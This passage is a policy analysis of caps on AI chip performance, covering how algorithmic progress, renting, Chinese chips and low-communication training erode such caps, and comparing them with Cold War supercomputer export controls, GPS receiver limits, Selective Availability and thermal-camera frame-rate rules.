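Al Ramiah and colleagues conclude that regulators should use link limits only alongside measures that track total computing. That seems right, because low-communication training makes it possible to train a model on slow chips joined by slow links, but does not reduce the arithmetic the chips have to do. As O'Gara and colleagues note, it would therefore affect a licence that counts each chip's work much less than it affects a link limit.

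### How quickly algorithms offset a cap

Better algorithms do reduce the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress in these terms: with better software, a developer needs less training compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The time needed to offset a cap is then

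years = ln(size of the cut) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

For a tenfold cut, this gives ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. After that, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could train a model as good as the one it could have trained at the start without the cap.

The yearly gain is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses several lower estimates, including about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues and about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a sixtyfold gain.

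| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to offset a sixfold cut | Time to offset a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | 7 months |

A critic of the sixtyfold figure replied that it relies on models such as Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match such a model with far less computing power. Catching up with an efficient model takes longer, so the lower rows of the table are more plausible for a capability that someone reached inefficiently.

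A developer can do a little better than the formula suggests by choosing when to start. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, any run that would last more than about 6.7 months (1 ÷ ln 6 years) will finish sooner if the developer waits for better algorithms. A tenfold cut in chip performance would stretch a 54-day run to 540 days, but a developer who waited six and a half months before starting would finish after about 400 days, a little under a year later than without the cap.

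### Why uncapped rivals gain too

The same algorithms also help developers whose chips are uncapped. If two developers both become six times more efficient, the one with ten times the computing power still has ten times as much, and it will have passed the old frontier by the time the capped developer gets there. Export controls aim to preserve a lead, so they can still work as algorithms improve, at least while both sides improve equally. But better algorithms would defeat a treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching a dangerous capability, because such a treaty relies on a fixed limit on computing power.

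The developer with more computing power may even gain more from the same innovation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, writes that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts saves about 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A capped developer that copied such methods would get only part of the benefit.

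Copying also requires access to the methods. If companies keep their best algorithms secret, a capped developer has to find its own, which takes computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under that formula, a developer with the same researchers and a tenth of the computing power would progress about 2.8 times more slowly, so it would need about 3.6 years to offset the tenfold cut instead of 1.3. The exponents are rough guesses, but they show that the time needed depends heavily on whether algorithms spread. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish many of their algorithms, and researchers change employers, so the true figure is probably closer to 1.3 years than to 3.6.

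Algorithmic progress may also be speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for experiments to keep up with its faster researchers. If algorithmic progress doubled in speed everywhere, it would make up for a tenfold cut in about eight months.

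### Frontier models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

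The 2024 US reporting proposal set a training-run threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so most of those models would have fallen below it, though Anthropic's clusters might still have been large enough to report. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10²⁷ operations is at least ten times what those models needed.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 32,500 H100s running at 40% of top speed, or about 217,000 H20s at the same percentage. The H20s would cost $2.6 billion at $12,000 each. So a cap would make a model of this size much more expensive to train, even if the model fell just below the proposed American reporting threshold.

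backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs less computing power than its designers assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that Kaplan had written about most Claude models, not all of them, and guessed that the strongest had used several times more. In his view, the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

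Sixteen H100s, the draft treaty's limit on unmonitored chips, would need about 500 years at 40% of top speed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so they are no threat today. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then after about three and a half years the same chips could train an equally capable model in one year. This is a good argument for thresholds that fall over time and for the treaty's restrictions on algorithm research, however unwelcome those would be.

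Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But he was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that companies agree to limit models based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss. This loss reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit on loss would not become outdated when algorithms improved, because better algorithms would lower the loss too.

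The main weakness of a limit on pretraining is that developers can improve a model afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 despite a worse loss than GPT-4.5, which scored 137. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, with its own safety risks. Nvidia's chip designers responded similarly to the export rules, by improving what the rules didn't limit.

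### Renting chips abroad

Renting is the cheapest substitute where it is legal. A customer could rent 1,000 H100s for 54 days for about $2.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate. Buying 6,000 capped chips to do the same work would cost $72 million, although the buyer could keep using them afterward.

The BIS rule of November 2026 closed part of this gap, but a data centre abroad can still rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies before the rule's condition on remote access applies. The defence bill, which was not yet law on 9 December 2026, would require licences for remote access itself.

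An allowance of that size is still useful. At 40% of top speed, 760 H100s would need just over four months to do as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3's main training stage. In a year they could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the European threshold for systemic risk. A customer could also rent chips from several unconnected operators and combine them using low-communication training. Ten operators with 750 H100s each would provide 7,500.

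Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud companies track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. Unless the companies also pooled their records across borders, a limit per operator would mainly leave the customer with ten contracts to manage and a slower training run.

### Chinese chips

A cap on American chips also loses much of its effect once buyers can get faster chips elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. By outside estimates, a 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a fifth fewer than an H100 but more than five times as many as an H20. If Huawei met its plan, its 2026 chips would together match the arithmetic speed of about 470,000 H100s.

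That was a production target, and Huawei's actual output depends on how many working chips its factories get from each wafer and on the supply of fast memory. But the target is consistent with the estimate of Chinese production in 2026 that Tang and Tran cite. Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. CSIS reports allegations that it used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Each 910C combines two of these chips, so they could be enough for about a million 910Cs.

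An H20-style cap on arithmetic has little effect on training for a Chinese developer that can get 910Cs, because it would train on those and perhaps buy H20s to run the finished model. But not all Chinese companies can get as many domestic chips as they want, and those that can't must use capped, rented or smuggled ones. American caps therefore still limit China's total supply of computing power, more than they limit its best-connected companies. The caps will constrain China less each year if Chinese output keeps doubling, unless American chips improve as quickly and the caps rise with them.

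This problem is specific to export controls. Under a treaty that included China, Huawei would have to build the same cap into its own chips, and inspectors would have to check its factories.

### Delay, cost and the number of copies

A developer can offset a tenfold cut in about 1.3 years, so the cut only delays them. That is long enough for Buterin's emergency brake, which aims for a delay of one to two years. It is too short for a treaty that might have to last decades, unless governments also slow the spread of algorithms or regularly lower the limits. The delay would be longer for developers who cannot afford extra chips or cannot copy their rivals' methods. The costs would stop most universities and small companies, but a large company or a government could pay them.

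A cap has a more lasting effect on how many copies of a model can run at once than on training. A developer can train for longer to make up for slow chips, but a company that wants a million AI agents working today needs the computing power today. With a model of 70 billion parameters, 100,000 H100s could serve up to 30 million users at once, while 100,000 H20s could serve up to 3.7 million. Real numbers would be lower, because each conversation also takes up memory. The owner could make up the difference by adding chips, which is easier than in training because copies that work separately hardly need to communicate. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to run a model.

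The number of copies will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. In Tadepalli's formula, a tenfold cut in computing power makes progress only 2.8 times slower, because human researchers keep working at the same pace. If AI systems did all the research labour, the cut would reduce labour as well as experiments, and progress would be ten times slower because the formula's exponents for the two add up to 1. A cap would then most slow a developer whose AI was improving itself, as long as the developer could not copy better algorithms from someone with uncapped chips.

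## Supercomputer export controls since the Cold War

Buyers of supercomputers found most of these substitutes decades ago. During and after the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers above a certain speed and supervised some of the buyers. These controls are the closest precedent for capping an AI chip's performance and placing conditions on its owner, and they lasted long enough to show what happens to a speed threshold as computers get faster.

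### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the armed forces of the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on what to restrict, and each enforced the list through its own export licences. Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, attributes the end of that policy to the personal computer. Factories around the world were making millions of small machines, and in January 1985 Commerce stopped controlling early models such as the IBM PC-XT.

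The fastest computers stayed under export control, but by then Japan could build them too, so customers could have bought from Japanese companies if the United States had acted alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to control exports jointly. For seven years they used an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest models, adding new ones that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. Manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary and that Japanese rivals got easier terms. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a published speed threshold and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications.

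The conditions depended on the buyer's country.

| Buyer's country | Conditions of sale |
|---|---|
| The United States and Japan | None |
| Major allies, such as Britain and France | Minimal |
| A wider group, such as South Korea and Sweden | A safeguards plan |
| Other countries | A safeguards plan, certified by the buyer's government |
| Restricted countries, such as Iran | All safeguards, though officials normally refused the licence |

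In a safeguards plan, the buyer agreed to restrictions on how it would use the machine. The plan could require 24-hour surveillance, limits on who could use the computer, and audit software that recorded the jobs it ran. The manufacturer's engineers also visited often to maintain the machine, and Goodman and colleagues report that suppliers relied on them to notice misuse. An owner who refused these visits would have struggled to keep a supercomputer of that period running.

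American officials also worried about foreigners using supercomputers inside the United States. A record released by the CIA shows an interagency group considering whether to bar citizens of CoCom's target countries from machines at universities and private companies. The options ranged from refusing visas to letting these users submit work indirectly while the computer's managers monitored it. The November 2026 rule on renting AI chips abroad deals with much the same problem.

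Logs and guards could show who was using a machine, but it was harder to tell what a calculation was for. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes a Cray sale to Israel under conditions that allowed aircraft design. Experts would have found it nearly impossible to distinguish air-flow calculations for aircraft from missile work. An American official who opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf" because skilled scientists could get around them.

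### The Indian Cray

India wanted at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time more than six of the ten days would have passed. But the same computer could help design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its main arms supplier was the Soviet Union.

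The United States and India were deadlocked over safeguards for about a year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, Washington was widely believed to have dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India had rejected both demands as violations of its sovereignty and had shown interest in a Japanese machine. The United States and Japan agreed on rules for competing over the sale, but Washington soon complained that Japan was not following them.

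India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In October 1987 the United States agreed to sell it the single-processor X-MP/14 instead, for about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month a minister told India's parliament that Washington did not consider the larger model "releasable", but that the smaller one used the same type of processor (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). Under the cap, India thus got the same technology in a smaller quantity, much as China later did when Nvidia switched off cores in the H20.

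The computer went into service at India's national weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, on 25 March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. This supervision seems to have had some effect. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that engineers working on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had tried and failed to get access to the weather computer for urgent calculations.

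India's second order went worse. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a March 1993 news report by Stuart Auerbach. Cray had built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore about three years earlier, but American officials spent two years arguing over safeguards, and the sale fell through in December 1992. Auerbach found the computer in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where engineers were using its insides to test spare parts. Nobody else wanted it because its technology was by then eleven years old.

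India had meanwhile spent another $10 million on developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors that anyone could buy. A Param cost about $350,000. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. This figure is evidently a ratio of theoretical top speeds. Goodman and colleagues give 1.5 billion operations per second for a Param with 64 processors, so 256 would reach about 6 billion, or 25 to 30 times the peak of one X-MP processor. The advantage on real programs would have been far smaller, because the Param's processors had to wait for one another's results. More than a hundred programmers at the centre that built the Param were still working on software for it in 1995.

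In Auerbach's report, Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, said that India's need to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". But Lisa Kjaer of Cray replied that the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies.

Kjaer's fear was exaggerated. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reported in 1996 that the Param's makers had sold 30 machines since 1991, only a handful abroad. At $350,000 each, these would have brought in $10.5 million, about the price of one Cray. By then Cray was selling in India again. Milhollin had a better case. India first sought an American supercomputer in the mid-1980s and had a rough equivalent of its own around 1991, so the controls kept such a machine from its weapons laboratories for perhaps five or six years. It is much less clear how much the delay hindered their work.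 India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Goodman and colleagues had concluded three years earlier that nobody needed a controlled computer to design a bomb that would explode.

### MTOPS, weighted teraflops and the rising threshold

From 1991 the controls used a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor the calculation was

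performance = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bit length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 16-bit operation as half. (TPP, the current measure for AI chips, would count the 16-bit operation as a quarter.) If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%, to allow for the time they lost waiting. Sixteen processors of 1,000 MTOPS each came to 1,000 + 15 × 750 = 12,250 MTOPS.

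Exporters could calculate the formula's score from a datasheet, but Goodman and colleagues listed many things it left out, including memory size and the speed of links between processors. They cited a NASA study in which slightly over half of the test programs were too big to run on any of the agency's workstations, whatever their speed. The formula also gave no score to a group of separate computers on a network.

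A new measure, adjusted peak performance, replaced it in April 2006. The change appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), and it followed an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom. The unit is the weighted teraflop:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

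The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the type in classic Cray machines, and 0.3 for others.

| Date | Threshold | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 million floating-point operations per second | Supercomputers under the US–Japan arrangement |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | The same |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers; 7,000 for civilian ones | 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia and India |
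| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, after a six-month delay; 12,300 for civilian ones | The same group |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The same group, with some changes |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same group |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Computers on the Wassenaar list |
| 2011 | 1.5 weighted teraflops | The same |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops | The same |

Between 1991 and 2002 the export-control threshold rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months. Even so, it often lagged behind the computers on the market. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's products now exceeded it. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the export rules.

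The 70-teraflop threshold, which appears in the control list of the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, is a poor guide to AI hardware because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 can reach 67 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic, so it scores about 20 at the lower weight, and a server with eight of them exceeds the limit. Nvidia's later B300 does 16-bit arithmetic more than twice as fast but has very little 64-bit capacity, so it scores only about 0.4. Under this measure alone, one machine could contain well over a hundred B300s before reaching the limit.

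### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to choose a threshold that anyone could check and repeat. They started from three conditions, all of which must hold if a control is to make sense:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need very fast computers.
- Some countries of concern have the skills and the armed forces to make use of the answers.
- The computers have features that let governments control them.

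The third condition sets a minimum for the threshold. A government can't control machines that a hostile country already makes or can easily get, so the threshold has to be higher than the speed of the fastest of those machines. The first condition sets a maximum, because the threshold has to be below the speed that the dangerous applications need. If the minimum rises above the maximum, no threshold can meet both conditions.

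To find the floor, the researchers looked at what makes a computer hard to track. Small machines are easier to move, and old ones are resold. Some models let the owner add processors without the maker's help, so a buyer could start with an uncontrolled version and upgrade it. When dealers sell a model, no single company has a full record of the sales, and many university and company departments can afford a machine that costs less than about half a million dollars. Manufacturers thought they would lose track of a model once between 200 and several thousand were in use. The researchers assumed that a popular model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, and put the floor in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

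To find the ceiling, they interviewed scientists and engineers and used a Pentagon database of about 700 military applications. One group of applications, including acoustic sensor development, required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, required at least about 10,000. So in 1995 a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would have passed the test.

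The range was already narrowing. The researchers expected the floor to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They noted that the computing power needed for a given task falls as algorithms improve, which lowers the ceiling, so they recommended a review at least once a year. In January 1996 the Clinton administration set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000, the top of the range, and left it there for three and a half years. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the floor from the start.

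Export controls could no longer restrict many applications by the time the study began. About two-thirds of the research and development programmes it examined could run adequately on groups of computers whose export governments could not control. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer repeated the analysis in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding applications that were extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

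Officials paid much more attention to the availability of computers than to their military uses. GAO's *Export Controls*, a February 2000 report from the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the administration had justified raising the limits by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either term or saying which security interests the controls were meant to protect. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) similarly found that the president's report on the increase to 85,000 MTOPS had not covered all the military uses of computers at that speed. The justification for the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, again concentrated on availability, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), and by then the threshold mostly reflected what the market had already sold.

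### Ten days' notice and a visit

The 1996 rules let exporters decide whether a buyer in China, Russia or another country of concern was civilian. In 1997 American companies shipped several fast computers without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress responded that November with a defence act that required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian in one of those countries. Commerce passed each notice to other agencies. If no agency objected within ten days, the exporter could ship the computer; otherwise it needed a licence.

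GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined the first 938 notices. Officials allowed 828 sales and objected to 101, and the other nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales unless the exporter applied again. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had earlier received fast computers without a licence. This was a fairly useful filter for a ten-day delay, though nobody recorded how many blocked buyers got a similar machine elsewhere. Some bought a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

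Buyers could also exploit upgrades that nobody had to report. A Defense Department study discussed in *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a congressional committee's report on China, warned that a customer could declare a machine below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors each below 2,000 MTOPS.

The same act required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a country of concern. Inspectors checked the serial number, looked for upgrades, asked who could use the machine remotely, and noted whether site security seemed too strict for a commercial business. The results for the first year were poor.

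| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China accounts for most of the failure. It allowed no visits to computers shipped before a June 1998 arrangement, and allowed visits to those shipped later only if they had a certificate from the Chinese government. American exporters did not have to obtain that certificate until February 1999. Outside China, inspectors reached just over half of the computers within the year. Commerce reported that all 104 completed visits were favourable, but in another visit that was still under way, inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two machines to a military user.

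Congress had also written the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for these visits into law, so when the administration raised its licensing limits in 1999, inspectors still had to visit computers that almost anyone could now buy without a licence. Commerce said the task would soon be impossible as computers became faster and cheaper. GAO replied that the department had no analysis to show when. In 2004 GAO reviewed visits for all kinds of dual-use goods and concluded that they gave only "limited assurance" of proper use. An inspector could confirm where a computer was on the day of the visit, but could determine much less about how it had been used in the preceding months.

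### How much time the controls bought

Goodman and colleagues judged that the controls had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. The machines those countries built themselves were far behind Western ones. The fastest computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million operations per second, compared with 160 million for the Cray-1 in 1976. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its tests in 1992, had about half the top speed of a Cray from 1984.

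Export controls don't fully explain the Soviet Union's lag of eight to ten years. The country made poor microchips, and its planners might have fallen behind in an open market too. But CoCom also restricted chips and the tools for making them, so the controls probably explain a fair part of the gap.

The controls quickly became less effective once cheap processors could do the same work. A buyer could assemble a fast computer from mass-market processors that no licence covered. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many slower ones, a practice known as clustering. GAO added that none of the three remedies Commerce had suggested would solve the problem. The administration evidently agreed about the cause, since it cited clustering when it raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS the following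 month.

The two readings therefore fit different periods. Until about 1990, controls on a few dozen expensive machines from two countries produced a delay of several years. During the 1990s the delay shrank each year, while the paperwork spread from supercomputers to office workstations. In 1995 linked workstations still did badly at weather prediction and other problems that needed constant communication between machines, so Goodman and colleagues did not base the floor on them. A country without a Cray could still do much of what it wanted, but more slowly and with more programmers.

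### The same test for AI chips

An AI server is more like the workstations that became uncontrollable than like a Cray, by most of the Stanford study's criteria. Eight H100s cost about $240,000, well under the $500,000 that the study treated as the start of a mass market. Nvidia has sold millions of AI chips, often through server builders and distributors, and designs them to work in large groups.

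Today's controls have an advantage over the Cold War rules because they cover the processors themselves, which very few factories can make. The earlier rules covered only the finished machine, so India could buy processors and build the Param. Chips that can prove their identity and location also give regulators better evidence than a visiting engineer's impressions. However, CoCom's members made nearly all the world's supercomputers, while China now makes its own AI chips.

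Those chips set the floor. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,500 by outside estimates, far above the limit of 4,800 that the United States used from 2023. Under a strict application of the test, an American TPP limit below 12,500 would withhold nothing from China. But the test works only if one machine is enough for the job. A weapons designer in 1995 needed a single fast computer, whereas an AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips, and Chinese factories can't yet meet demand. The floor for AI is therefore better measured as the total computing power a country can obtain without American chips.

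The ceiling is harder to estimate. Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers who had already designed a fighter aircraft how small a computer would have been adequate, but nobody has trained the AI systems that regulators fear most, so any estimate of the computing power they need is a guess. Outsiders have recently overestimated the computing power behind even ordinary models, judging by Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 releases. The ceiling would also have to apply to clusters or training runs, not to single chips.

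The Bureau of Industry and Security has already brought back limited supervision of buyers. Its January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 to show that they have adequate security procedures. If a million H200s went to China under that rule, they would fill about 125,000 servers, more than 300 times the number of computers that Commerce failed to inspect properly in 1998. Large buyers would keep thousands of servers in one building, so inspectors might need to visit only a few hundred sites, though they would still need Beijing's permission to enter.

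## Limits built into other products

The supercomputer controls restricted who could buy a machine and relied on guards, logs and visits after the sale. Governments and manufacturers have also built limits into satellite navigation receivers, thermal cameras, machine tools, graphics cards and encryption software. These limits have to work even if the owner tries to get around them. Some have lasted more than 15 years, while one failed within a month because the company that designed it made a mistake.

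### Receivers that stop at missile speed

The same cheap satellite navigation receiver could guide a delivery van or a missile, so American rules long treated a receiver as military equipment if it could report a position above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) while travelling at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or more. Airliners stay well below both figures, while a ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometres reaches about 1,700 metres per second. Engineers still call the two figures the CoCom limits, after the Cold War export-control committee.

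Makers of civilian receivers usually put the cut-off in firmware, which stops the receiver from reporting its position once it passes the limit. Spangelo, Bennett and colleagues note in *Design and Implementation of the GPS Subsystem for the Radio Aurora Explorer* that some makers apply the cut-off only when a receiver exceeds both the speed and altitude limits, and others when it exceeds either one. A receiver that cuts off at either limit can't track a weather balloon at 30 kilometres, even though the balloon drifts slowly.

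The maker can also remove the cut-off. The Radio Aurora Explorer team launched two small research satellites in 2010 and 2011. Each carried an ordinary NovAtel receiver with upgraded firmware that had no CoCom limits. The receiver cost less than $3,000, while receivers designed for space cost at least a hundred times as much. Not every vendor could supply such firmware. The satellite company GomSpace still advertises a similar product in *Customised Dual-Frequency NovAtel OEM-719 GPS kit for nanosatellites* and warns that export restrictions may apply in some markets.

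In 2014, the United States dropped the two-part test and added a control on airborne receivers that work above 600 metres per second, according to Inside GNSS's *U.S. Eases Export Regulations for GPS Receivers*. That figure comes from an international agreement on missile technology, and typical commercial receivers face only light controls, according to Kim's *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (2022). Makers have been slow to change their products. A reply on the Quectel Forums' *LG290P altitude limit* page still cited the old figures to a customer who wanted a higher altitude limit. The data sheet for u-blox's *MAX-M10N-00B* (2025) lists limits of 500 metres per second and 80 kilometres. The receiver runs only firmware signed by the maker.

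The speed limit has lasted, but it has little effect on the weapons that now use these parts most. Iran's best-known attack drone flies at about 50 metres per second, a tenth of the receiver's limit. In January 2023, u-blox (2023) reported seeing pictures of its chips in an Iranian drone that Russia had used in Ukraine. The circuit board had apparently come out of a civilian product, such as an electric bicycle or a pet tracker. Ukrainian officials showed CBS News evidence that recovered drones contained American-made navigation components, which Russia was using with its own satellite system, GLONASS.

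A signed-firmware cut-off that the maker can lift for approved buyers is technically very similar to a firmware cap on an AI chip, but the buyers' motives differ. Hardly any buyer needs a receiver that works at 600 metres per second, while almost every buyer of an AI chip wants it to run faster. The few governments that want receivers for missile guidance can build their own, because the format of the civilian signal is public.

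### The deliberate error in civilian GPS

The American government also limited the accuracy of the signal itself. From March 1990 its GPS satellites slightly altered their clock signals and the orbital data they broadcast. With this feature, called Selective Availability, civilian receivers gave positions that were within about 100 metres of the true location 95% of the time. The alterations followed a secret code, so military receivers could remove them. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing from 2000, adds that the size of the error was adjustable and that the error changed in a way that kept users from quickly averaging it out.

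No owner could tamper with this limit, since it was in orbit. But users could measure the error and subtract it, a method known as differential GPS:

1. A ground station sits at a point whose exact position surveyors have already measured.
2. The station compares the satellite signals it receives with the signals it should receive there.
3. It broadcasts the difference by radio.
4. Receivers in the area use the difference to correct their own measurements.

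The method works because nearby receivers all get nearly the same error. It also removes natural errors, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so it gave positions to within 1 to 7 metres, which was more accurate than GPS alone would have been without the deliberate error. The deliberate error made the method more expensive, because stations had to send corrections fast enough to keep up with it. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) calculated that without the deliberate error, a correction for a satellite's clock would stay accurate to 20 centimetres for about 22 minutes.

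American agencies were building some of the correction systems. The Coast Guard was setting up a network for ships and the aviation authority was planning one for aircraft, so the government was spending money to correct an error it was adding itself. The National Research Council recommended turning the error off at once and keeping the ability to restore it for three years. It expected jamming to work better, since an army can jam the civilian signal in a war zone without affecting anyone elsewhere. It also thought that ending the error might discourage other countries from building rival systems.

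The limit was meant to hinder enemies, but it had already handicapped American forces in the Gulf War, the first large war after its introduction. They did not have enough military receivers and also used civilian ones, so the government set the error to zero from September 1990 until July 1991.

In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the deliberate error in GPS signals within ten years, and he did so in May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited assessments that the change would have minimal impact on national security, and pointed out that the armed forces could now deny GPS to a single region. More than four million receivers were probably in use by then. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the signals, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according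 to the official history *Selective Availability*.

For AI chips, this is the clearest warning that a tamper-proof limit can still fail. Users got the result the limit was meant to prevent without tampering with it, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 over slow connections. One correction station served every receiver in range, much as one published training method serves every developer with capped chips. The comparison is weaker for limits on arithmetic speed, because a radio broadcast cannot supply the missing calculations.

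### Thermal cameras at nine frames a second

Thermal cameras form pictures from heat, so they work in darkness. Electricians use them to find overheating wires, and soldiers use them to find people and vehicles. American export rules distinguish the two uses partly by frame rate, measured in hertz (pictures per second). Under guidance from the U.S. Department of Energy, companies can sell cameras of 9 hertz or less to most countries without a licence. Exceptions include Iran and North Korea. Faster cameras, typically 30 or 60 hertz, face stricter controls. Many manufacturers offer the same model in a slow and a fast version.

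The limit suits its purpose fairly well. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour moves about 3 metres between pictures at 9 hertz, but only about half a metre at 60 hertz, so a 9-hertz camera is poor for aiming at moving targets. An electrician looking for an overheating wire loses very little, because the wire does not move.

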